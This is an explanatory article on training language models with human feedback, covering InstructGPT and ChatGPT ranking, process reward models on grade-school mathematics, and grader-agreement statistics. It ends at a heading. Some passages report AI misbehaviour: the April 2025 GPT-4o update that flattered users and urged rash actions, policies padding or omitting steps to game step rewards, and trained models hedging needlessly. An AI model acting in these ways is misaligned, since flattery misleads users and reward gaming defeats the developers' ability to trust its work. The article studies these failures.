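# Human feedback as a reward for reasoning steps: from ranking ChatGPT's answers to grading each step

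## Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. People compare or score what a model has written, a separate model learns to predict those judgements, and training then pushes the original model towards text with high predicted scores. OpenAI made the method famous with ChatGPT, for which people ranked whole answers. But a model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, and judging the answer alone does not show which parts of that reasoning were sound. Researchers have therefore also collected human judgements of single reasoning steps, beginning in 2022 with an experiment on grade-school mathematics at Google's DeepMind laboratory.

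### One problem in five steps

The terms policy, state, action and reward come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. In the example of a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. In RLHF, the policy usually receives one reward for the complete response, whatever its length.

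Take this problem. A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sets 12 rolls aside for the staff, packs the rest in bags of 4 and sells every bag for $3. The ingredients cost $10. How much does the baker earn after costs? The right answer is $35. A policy might write:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 rolls.
2. 72 − 12 = 60 rolls to sell.
3. 60 ÷ 4 = 16 bags.
4. 16 × $3 = $48.
5. $48 − $10 = $38.

The five lines together are the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, and each line is a step. Step 3 contains a mistake, since 60 divided by 4 is 15. The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct, but it relies on the wrong result from step 3.

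A program can compare 38 with 35 and return a reward of 0 without any human judgement. Lambert describes training with such automatic checks on mathematics and code as the core of recent reasoning models. No such program exists for an explanation of opportunity cost, for example, so people have to judge it. Nobody can read every output that training produces, so developers train a reward model on a sample of human labels and use it to score the rest.

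When the labels are comparisons, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the probability that a grader prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the graders' choices. Reward models for reasoning more often predict whether an answer or step is correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on final results, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on steps. On the baker's problem, a good ORM would return a low probability for the solution, and a good PRM would return high probabilities for steps 1 and 2 and a low one for step 3.

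### Credit assignment

The solution above earned a reward of 0, and any of its five steps might be the cause. Working out which one is the problem of credit assignment. One solution and one outcome reward are not enough to solve it, because training then tends to make all five steps less likely, including the two sound ones. The difference between sound and faulty steps shows only over many attempts. Suppose the policy writes "15 bags" half of the time and "16 bags" the other half, and makes no other mistakes. The reward is then always 1 after "15" and always 0 after "16", so training gradually makes "15" more likely and "16" less likely.

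If a grader marks steps 1 and 2 correct and step 3 incorrect, that one graded attempt shows where the reasoning went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) believe that this explains why reward models trained on step labels did better in their experiments. They add that the advantage should be largest on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error and one more failure carries little information. For example, a policy that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, completes five steps without a mistake in 59% of attempts, but fifty steps in only about one attempt in 200. On the fifty-step problems, an outcome reward would be 0 almost every time, while a grader looking for the first mistake would confirm about nine good steps on average before finding it.

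Outcome rewards can also reinforce wrong steps. Suppose step 3 gives 16 bags and step 4 then reads 16 × $3 = $45. The two mistakes cancel and the final answer is still $35, so training reinforces both. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), who ran the DeepMind experiment, count this as a trace error, meaning that the final answer is correct but at least one step is wrong.

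Steps that follow an error can be hard to label. Step 4 of the original solution correctly multiplies sixteen by three to get 48, but there are not sixteen bags. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that correctness may become ambiguous after the first error, and uses the position of that error instead. Uesato and colleagues had graders mark the first major mistake and counted everything from there on as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues mostly stopped labelling at the first mistake.

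### Correctness, progress and the chance of success

A step can be labeled for whether it is correct, whether it helps, or how likely a right answer is from that point. The table shows all three labels for the baker's problem, with illustrative percentages.

| Text so far ends with | Is the last step correct? | Chance of a right final answer | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | – | 70% | – |
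| Step 1: 72 rolls | Yes | 75% | +5 |
| Step 2: 60 rolls | Yes | 80% | +5 |
| Step 3: 16 bags | No | 10% | −70 |
| Step 4: $48 | Ambiguous | 4% | −6 |
| Step 5: $38 | Ambiguous | 0% | −4 |

The chance after step 3 is above zero because the policy may still notice the slip and go back.

Anyone who can divide can check whether step 3 is correct, but the chance that it leads to a correct final answer depends on who finishes the solution. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as this chance, given the problem and the steps so far. Researchers usually estimate it by having a model complete the solution from that step many times and counting the right answers. This needs no graders, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such estimates take a lot of computation and can drift from the actual correctness of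 steps. A strong model might recover from "16 bags" nine times out of ten, and the step would then score 90% even though 60 ÷ 4 is not 16.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. In their example, one step from a promising partial solution lowers that chance by 5 points, while another from a weaker partial solution raises it by 20. A search that ranks partial solutions by their chance of success keeps the harmful step and discards the useful one. Similarly, restating the question is correct and leaves a high chance of success high, but achieves nothing. They also doubt that steps should be rewarded for correctness, since a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach the answer.

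They point out a problem with their own proposal. The changes in the table add up to −70 points, which is the final result (0%) minus the starting chance (70%). If the chances are the policy's own, rewarding the changes leads to the same training update as rewarding the outcome alone. So they measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover. It must not be so strong that it recovers from any mistake, or so weak that it nearly always fails. With these automated rewards, reinforcement learning needed five to six times fewer samples than with an ORM, and its final accuracy was more than 6% higher. This is good evidence for rewarding progress, but not for human step labels, because no person judged the steps.

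Instructions to human graders tend to mix correctness with progress. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as either incorrect information or a step that the policy would have to undo to reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues told graders to mark a correct step "positive" if it moved towards the solution and "neutral" if it didn't. Judging progress requires some idea of where the solution is going, which is harder than checking a division. And no one can tell by reading a step how often a particular model would succeed from there. People are therefore best placed to judge correctness, but it is not obvious that a policy should be trained on correctness.

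### Choosing a solution and training a policy

A reward model has two main uses. One is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N solutions and the one with the highest score is selected. This does not change the policy. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models only this way and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. A PRM scores every step, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities to get one score per solution. If the steps in the baker's solution get 0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90, the product is about 0.08, so a rival with 0.95 on all five steps, whose product is about 0.77, is selected instead.

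In reinforcement learning, the scores become rewards, and training changes the policy to raise them. Flaws in the reward model can do much more damage here than in best-of-N, which only chooses among texts that the policy would have written anyway. There, a flaw matters only when one of the N solutions happens to benefit from it. Training repeats the selection over thousands of rounds and moves the policy towards anything that scores well, including kinds of text that no grader ever saw. As Zheng, Zhu and colleagues write in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), "Good Classifiers do not always make Good Navigators." The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a PRM rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

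The formula that turns step scores into a reward matters too. Suppose the reward is the sum of each step's probability of being correct. Five steps at 0.95 give 4.75. Adding five restatements of the problem at 0.99 each raises the total to 9.70, so the policy is rewarded for padding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a version that uses the logarithm of the probability. A step at 0.95 then lowers the reward by 0.05 and a step at 0.10 lowers it by 2.3, so padding no longer helps. But because every step now lowers the reward, the policy can gain by leaving steps out. Zheng and colleagues describe another proposal, in which the lowest-scoring step determines the reward.

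### Measuring whether graders agree

None of this helps if a second competent grader would have labelled the same steps differently. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It flatters graders when most items deserve the same verdict. Suppose two graders each accept 90% of solutions but decide at random which ones. They both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone produces 82% agreement. This is the expected agreement as the statistical paper *Beyond kappa* defines it. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders cover:

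κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the graders agree on 87% of solutions, kappa is (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.28. If each had accepted half of the solutions, expected agreement would be 50%, and the same 87% would give a kappa of 0.74. The DeepMind experiment had similar results to the first case, with 87% agreement on whether whole traces were correct and a kappa of 0.34.

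Counting cases shows why the figure is low. Out of 200 solutions, each grader rejects 20. At 87% agreement, they reject only 7 of the same ones, so each grader misses or disputes the fault in 13 of the 20 solutions the other rejects.

Statisticians disagree about how to treat such results. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all the trials fell under "individual", agreement was 84%, and kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.88 on the same data. For the imaginary graders above, AC1 would be 0.84, compared with a kappa of 0.28. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* makes a related objection, that two experts may accept most items because most are in fact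 good, and kappa does not count this agreement in their favour. The objection is fair where the common verdict matters as much as the rare one. It matters less for step labels, because their main purpose is to find mistakes, and a low kappa correctly shows that the graders do not find the same ones.

### Five requirements

Rewarding reasoning steps on the strength of human judgement requires five things.

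1. **A definition of a step.** The baker's solution falls into lines by itself. A proof or a computer program does not. Zheng and colleagues note that most systems simply cut at line breaks or similar marks, and that in code a cut after every line breaks the context while a cut after every function loses the detail that step labels were supposed to add.

2. **A judgement that people can make reliably.** Graders need to know which question they are answering, and different graders have to find the same mistakes.

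3. **Enough qualified graders.** The work grows with the number of steps: solutions in two common test sets for PRMs average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, according to Zheng and colleagues. They also expect a ceiling on difficult material, where graders may reject a valid step because they cannot follow it.

4. **A way to turn labels into rewards that resists gaming.** The reward has to hold up while a policy trains against it, when padding, omission and confident wording may all become profitable.

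5. **An acceptable effect on the reasoning text itself.** Lightman and colleagues expected step rewards to make reasoning easier to interpret, since the policy learns to follow a process that people endorse. But Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace need not represent the computation inside the network. Rewards for good-looking steps might then improve the text and leave the computation as it was, and a developer who reads the trace to find out what the model is doing would learn less from it than before.

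## ChatGPT: people compare whole answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 with only a short description of its training, which mostly referred readers to an earlier model, InstructGPT. The InstructGPT paper gives the numbers of graders, prompts and labels, and is the closest thing to a published account of how ChatGPT was trained. People judged only complete answers, and the training algorithm then calculated how to divide the resulting reward among individual words.

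### Graders and prompts

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompt and wrote answers to delicate requests. The researchers also did the flagging and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least about 75% of the time and whose written answers scored an average of 6 out of 7. They treated these thresholds as flexible and used their judgement to make the final choice.

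This test selected graders for tact and agreement with the researchers, not for subject knowledge. Of the 19 graders who answered a survey, 17 had a degree and none had a doctorate. Graders were generally supposed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. This was workable because most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who rarely asked for anything technical. Graders classified 46% of the prompts as "generation" (for instance, a story about a bear at the beach), 12% as open questions and 11% as brainstorming, and there was no separate category for mathematics.

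The prompts went into three datasets.

| Dataset | Training prompts | What graders added | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 13,000 | A written answer to each prompt | Teach GPT-3 to answer instructions |
| Rankings | 33,000 | An ordering of 4 to 9 answers per prompt | Train the reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing | Train the policy |

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate the graders' demonstrations. These averaged only 38 tokens (words or parts of words) when a grader had written the prompt and 88 when a customer had. The baker's five-line solution would have been fairly long by comparison, and many answers contained no reasoning to judge.

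In the second stage, graders saw several model-written answers to one prompt. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it invented facts, ignored an explicit constraint or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. None of the questions covered whether one part of an answer followed from another.

The researchers also had to tell graders what "best" meant. While collecting training data, they told graders to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness because, they write, this was what they cared about. The reward model therefore learned from different priorities than the ones graders later used to judge the trained policy. For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions suggested asking which answer one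 would rather receive from a customer assistant. That question makes sense for a product, but graders can answer it without checking the reasoning.

### From a ranking to a score

Ranking was a way to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. For 33,000 prompts, this makes between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before removing ties. But comparisons from one ranking overlap, because a grader who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model was trained on each answer up to K − 1 times in a single pass and overfitted, meaning it fitted the training labels too closely and predicted new ones less well. They solved this by keeping all comparisons from one prompt in the same update.

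The reward model was itself a language model, with 6 billion parameters, modified to output one number for a prompt and a complete answer. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula. For each prompt x, training minimises

loss = − average over all pairs of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here r is the score, y_w is the answer the grader ranked higher, y_l is the one ranked lower, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the gap between their scores into a probability.

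Suppose a grader ranks four answers A, B, C and D in that order, and the reward model currently gives them 1.2, 0.2, 0.5 and −1.0. For A and B the gap is 1.0, so the model's probability for the grader's choice is 73% and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. All six pairs look like this:

| Pair (preferred first) | Gap in scores | Probability given to the grader's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
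| A, C | 0.7 | 67% | 0.40 |
| A, D | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 |
| B, C | −0.3 | 43% | 0.85 |
| B, D | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |
| C, D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |

The average is 0.36. The reward model ranks B and C in the wrong order, and that pair contributes the most to the average. It also causes the largest correction, because the correction to each pair's gap is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong order, which is 57% for B and C and 27% for A and B.

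The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. The researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores until the graders' own demonstrations averaged 0. A score of 1.2 therefore means that the reward model predicts the answer is better than a typical human demonstration, but the answer may still be wrong. As Lambert points out about the labels, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. If four attempts at the baker's problem end in $38, $41, $48 and $60, a grader will still rank one of them first, and may well choose the one with the clearest layout.

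### Training the policy

The third stage used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. Training raises the following quantity:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π_RL(pretraining text)

The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to that reply, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the model assigned to it before reinforcement learning began. The log of their ratio, averaged over the policy's replies, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient β, set to 0.02, determines how heavily that movement is penalized.

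For example, suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the policy now gives each of them a 10% higher probability than the starting model did. The log ratio is 200 × log 1.1, or about 19, and the penalty is 0.02 × 19 = 0.38. If the reward model scores the reply at 1.2, the final reward is 0.82. The penalty also lowers the reward for using an odd phrase that the reward model scores highly, because the starting model would hardly ever have written it.

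The penalty matters because the reward model is only a prediction of what graders like. When Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0, people rated the trained model's answers poorly. Setting β to 2 also gave poor results because it kept the model too close to where it started. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

The last term, with γ = 27.8, mixes in ordinary text prediction. The researchers added it because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's scores on several standard tests. One of these, DROP, consists of questions about a paragraph that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 35.3 on DROP. After PPO, it scored 27.8 without the extra term and 33.3 with it. The term recovered most of the loss, but training on preferences still did not improve this model's reasoning as measured by DROP.

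In each batch of PPO training, the policy writes 512 replies. The algorithm then makes tokens that led to better results than expected more likely, and the others less likely. To keep each update small, it stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has changed by more than 20%. In total, the policy wrote about 256,000 replies, roughly eight for each of the 31,000 prompts.

### One score spread over many tokens

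A reply of 200 tokens gets one score, but PPO needs a signal for each token that indicates whether to make it more or less likely. A second network, the value function, makes this possible by predicting from the text so far the total reward that the finished reply will earn. In InstructGPT, the value function started as a copy of the reward model and continued to learn from the scores that replies received.

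For the baker's solution with its 16 bags, the value function might predict a score of 0.5 before the reply begins, 0.6 after the first two steps, and 0.2 after "16 bags". The reward model might then give the finished reply −0.1. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the changes are +0.1, −0.4 and −0.3, which add up to −0.6, the difference between the final score and the first prediction. PPO credits each token with the change at that point plus a shrinking share of later changes. Training would therefore discourage "16 bags" more strongly than the two sound steps before it.

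Computationally, this is a step-wise reward, but no person judged step 3. The value function was trained on the reward model's scores, and the reward model was trained on rankings of whole answers. The value function can therefore locate a fault only if that kind of fault usually lowers the final score. If graders tend to overlook a wrong division in a neat solution, the reward model will score such solutions highly, the value function will learn to predict a high score after "16 bags", and training will reinforce the mistake.

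It also adds no new information about what people want, but it reduces noise. Without it, every token in a reply would get the same credit, and training would need many more replies to distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. The KL penalty also gives each token its own number, but that number measures only distance from the starting model.

### How often graders agreed

The graders who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited a second group from the same companies, without the screening test, who produced no training data. These held-out graders agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not visibly raise agreement among graders, though it had selected them for agreeing with the researchers rather than with each other. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier OpenAI project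 on summaries, in which the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons.

These figures are lower than the 87% from the DeepMind experiment on reasoning traces, but chance agreement is also lower here. Two graders choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time, so, ignoring ties, 72.6% agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45, and 77.3% gives about 0.55. Both are above the 0.34 for the traces. Graders therefore agreed more, beyond chance, on which of two answers they liked than on whether a chain of arithmetic was sound.

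Two graders can disagree about whole answers without either being mistaken, though, since one may prefer a short answer and the other a thorough one. When two people disagree about whether 60 ÷ 4 is 16, one of them is wrong. A preference model can treat differences in taste as a matter of degree, so a 73% probability that people prefer one answer is a reasonable summary of divided opinion, but it would be an odd result for a step label.

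The reward model predicted the choices of graders like those it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy. To test it on unfamiliar people, the researchers divided the graders into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and accuracy fell to 69.6%. (An appendix swaps the two numbers, apparently by mistake.) The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so it is weak evidence of how well the scores would suit the general public.

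Disagreement among the graders limits how far the reward model could have improved on 72%. If graders judge independently and every pair is equally contested, agreement of 72.6% means that each grader picks the more popular answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A perfect reward model would then match a single grader's choice in about 84% of cases. If instead some pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin tosses, the limit is 72.6%. The true limit lies somewhere between the two, so the reward model was either at it or up to 12 points below.

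More labels per comparison would settle this, but most comparisons had only one because of the cost. With a single label, developers cannot distinguish a careless click from a minority opinion. They also cannot see how much of the answer the grader took into account. Lambert lists "prefix bias" among the known faults of preference data, meaning that the beginning of an answer has a disproportionate effect on which answer people choose. A label for a five-step answer may therefore mostly reflect the first two steps, and the mistake in step 3 may not have affected it at all. OpenAI later found errors in ChatGPT's training data with the help of a critic model.

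### Costs and gains

The InstructGPT paper describes the resources needed for the whole procedure as modest compared with the original training of GPT-3, but it quantifies only the computation. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second), and the supervised stage took 4.9. GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two stages together used less than 2% as much. The paper mentions human work only to explain the use of single labels and the ranking of up to nine answers at a time. In the survey, 17 of 19 graders agreed that they had been paid fairly.

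Lambert writes that a smaller commercial contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches because the instructions are still changing. Preference labels work best on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so a dataset loses value as the model changes, and the developer has to buy more. Ouyang and colleagues collected most comparisons on answers from their supervised models and only some on answers from models already trained with PPO.

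Graders preferred answers from OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with helpful examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Part of the gain came from the demonstrations, so a comparison with the model trained on demonstrations alone better measures what the rankings contributed. Graders preferred InstructGPT to that model 73% of the time. Graders who hadn't supplied training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers included invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

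Some of the model's new faults can be traced to the labels. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and that many factors were involved. The researchers suspect their own instructions caused this kind of answer. They had told graders to reward epistemic humility, so graders may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned the same preference. A ranking records that the hedged answer won, but not that the grader liked the admission of doubt in an answer about medicine and would have found it silly in one about pumpkins.

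### From single prompts to conversations

ChatGPT used the same three stages, and OpenAI's launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022) describes only "slight differences" in how it collected the data. For the demonstrations, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. For the rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It repeated the process several times, starting from a model in the GPT-3.5 series. The announcement does not give the number of trainers or labels, or any rate of agreement.

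In one sense, people judged ChatGPT's conversations step by step, with each reply as a step. A trainer ranking versions of the fourth message sees the three messages before it and judges which version is best at that point. Lambert describes a variant in which people choose between answers at every turn and the conversation continues from the one they chose. In training, each turn can then serve as a separate prompt, with the earlier turns as context.

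In the baker's problem, whether a trainer can judge each step separately depends on how the student asks. If the student asks for the number of rolls, then the number left to sell, then the number of bags, each answer is a separate message, and a trainer could reject "16 bags" without rejecting the two correct replies before it. If the student asks only for the profit, all five calculations appear in one message, and the trainer gives them a single rank.

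Conversations also differ from reasoning traces with step-wise rewards in how later results affect the reward for earlier steps. InstructGPT's episodes ended after one reply, and ChatGPT's presumably did too, since OpenAI says it used the same methods. When an episode ends there, a reply gets no reward for what it makes possible later. The benefit of a clarifying question, for example, comes in the next message, when the model knows what the user wants, but a trainer has to rank the question against complete answers before that message exists. In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI lists as a limitation that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when ideally it would have asked. OpenAI does not say why, but rewards that stop at the end of a reply would encourage this guessing.

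Two other limitations on OpenAI's list bear more directly on reasoning. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and OpenAI says this was partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The reward came from trainers' preferences, so training did not discourage mistakes that trainers could not recognise. The model was also too wordy, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. This bias is unhelpful when training a model to reason well, since a derivation with more steps looks more thorough whether or not the steps are needed.

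### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Paid graders work from instructions. ChatGPT's users, who far outnumber them, can also rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

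OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Developers give each signal a weight. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

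OpenAI does not give the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, training favours the frank reply. With equal weights, the frank reply gets 0.60 and the flattering reply gets 0.65, so training favours flattery even though the primary signal has not changed.

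It is unclear how new this use of ratings was. On the day OpenAI published its explanation, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never used the thumbs data this way before, after collecting it for years (Willison, 2025). But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, mentions such ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches models to follow its principles. Possibly the ratings had already entered training by another route, and only the separate reward signal was new. In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

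A user's rating differs from a grader's ranking in ways that favour agreement. Users are not told to put truth above comfort, do not see an alternative reply, and rate answers to their own questions, about their own plans and quarrels. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the former OpenAI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. InstructGPT's graders mostly judged replies to other people's prompts, so they could misread what the customer had wanted, but they had no personal stake in being told they were right.

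The tests before release did not stop the update. None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, and the results of its general tests of model behaviour looked good. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had recently learned to earn better ratings was likely to do well. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test results and the user trial. It later called this the wrong decision.

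The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, when OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. Judging smaller parts of an answer might not have prevented the episode, because a reply that encourages a rash plan may contain no false statement that a grader could mark as an incorrect step. The fault lies in the effect of the whole reply on the reader.

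### What OpenAI discloses about its models of 2026

A smaller incident shows how rewards for whole outputs can still reinforce features that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often. The company traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words.

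This is a very small failure of credit assignment. An output that scores well for being playful also happens to mention a goblin, and training reinforces both. The habit then grew by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI does not say whether people or a program produced this reward, so the case is evidence about rewards for whole outputs in general, not about human graders. OpenAI does say that such outputs can be reused in training as examples to imitate or as preference data, which suggests that some kind of ranking was still part of the process in April 2026.

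OpenAI's formal documents say less. The GPT-5.6 system card (a safety report published with a model), from July 2026, lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the training data. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has no such phrase. It says that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trying different strategies and recognising its mistakes, but not who or what decided what counted as a mistake. Elsewhere the card credits improvements in alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't say who did the grading. One of its tests does use feedback from people. It takes conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and checks whether the new model repeats those errors.

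According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form published under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, subject to their privacy settings. OpenAI and its suppliers also create data for many kinds of tasks, and experienced professionals helped to produce examples of real knowledge work. These professionals differ from InstructGPT's 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose mainly for their judgement of sensitive content. But the form does not mention preference labels or reward models. The professionals may have written tasks, model answers, grading criteria or all of these.

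So we can't tell from these documents how much of GPT-6 Astra's reward came from people, or how often those people agreed. A ranking would also cover less of what the model writes than it did for InstructGPT, whose graders saw everything the model had written. GPT-6 Astra can produce a long internal chain of thought before it replies, and a person who compares two replies judges only the final text. OpenAI has chosen not to reward the chain of thought directly, so even if people compared the answers carefully, they would not separately judge most of the written reasoning.

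## Grade-school mathematics: DeepMind compares step labels with final answers

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind hired people to judge reasoning one step at a time. They call their study the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers for a task in natural language. Both kinds of feedback led to about the same share of right answers, but they differed in how often the reasoning behind a right answer was faulty.

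The comparison used GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at OpenAI for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), and had people write both the problems and the worked solutions. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, like the baker's, and a bright middle-school pupil should manage all of them. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it. In 2022 these problems were still hard for language models, and the best published system got 16.8% of the test problems wrong. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a small model with 7 billion parameters gets 6.2% wrong when it answers each problem eight times and takes the most common answer.

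### One mark labels every step

A grader saw the problem, GSM8K's reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake, if any did. The researchers labelled every step before the mark "correct", and the marked step and everything after it "incorrect". Each label describes the whole solution up to that point, not the single step. In the baker's problem, a mark on "16 bags" gives the labels correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect, incorrect.

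This produced about six labels per judgement, as the final training set had 9,856 step labels from only 1,560 solutions. But one mistake by a grader can make several labels wrong. For example, a grader who overlooks "16 bags" and puts the mark on step 5 gives both step 3 and step 4 the wrong label.

Of 91 candidates for grading the solutions, 21 passed the qualifying test. The test used solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake, and candidates had to find that mistake in at least three-quarters of them. Two graders then labelled the same solutions for a fifth of the training problems. Four of the 21 agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time, and the researchers checked and found that these four had usually made the errors. The researchers removed the four graders' work, which made up 21% of the labels, leaving 530 of the 675 problems.

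To get the most from a limited budget, the researchers used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, with three solutions for each. They do not report the hours worked or the total cost, but they state DeepMind's policy of paying at least a living wage.

The ORM's labels, by contrast, needed no human graders. The policy wrote 96 solutions for each of about 7,100 training problems, and a program compared each final answer with the correct one. This produced about 680,000 labelled solutions, over 400 times the 1,560 that people had judged. Because the human dataset was so small, the researchers built the PRM by training the finished ORM further on the step labels, rather than starting from scratch. The PRM therefore also drew on what the ORM had learned from final answers.

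### Keeping the best of 96 steps

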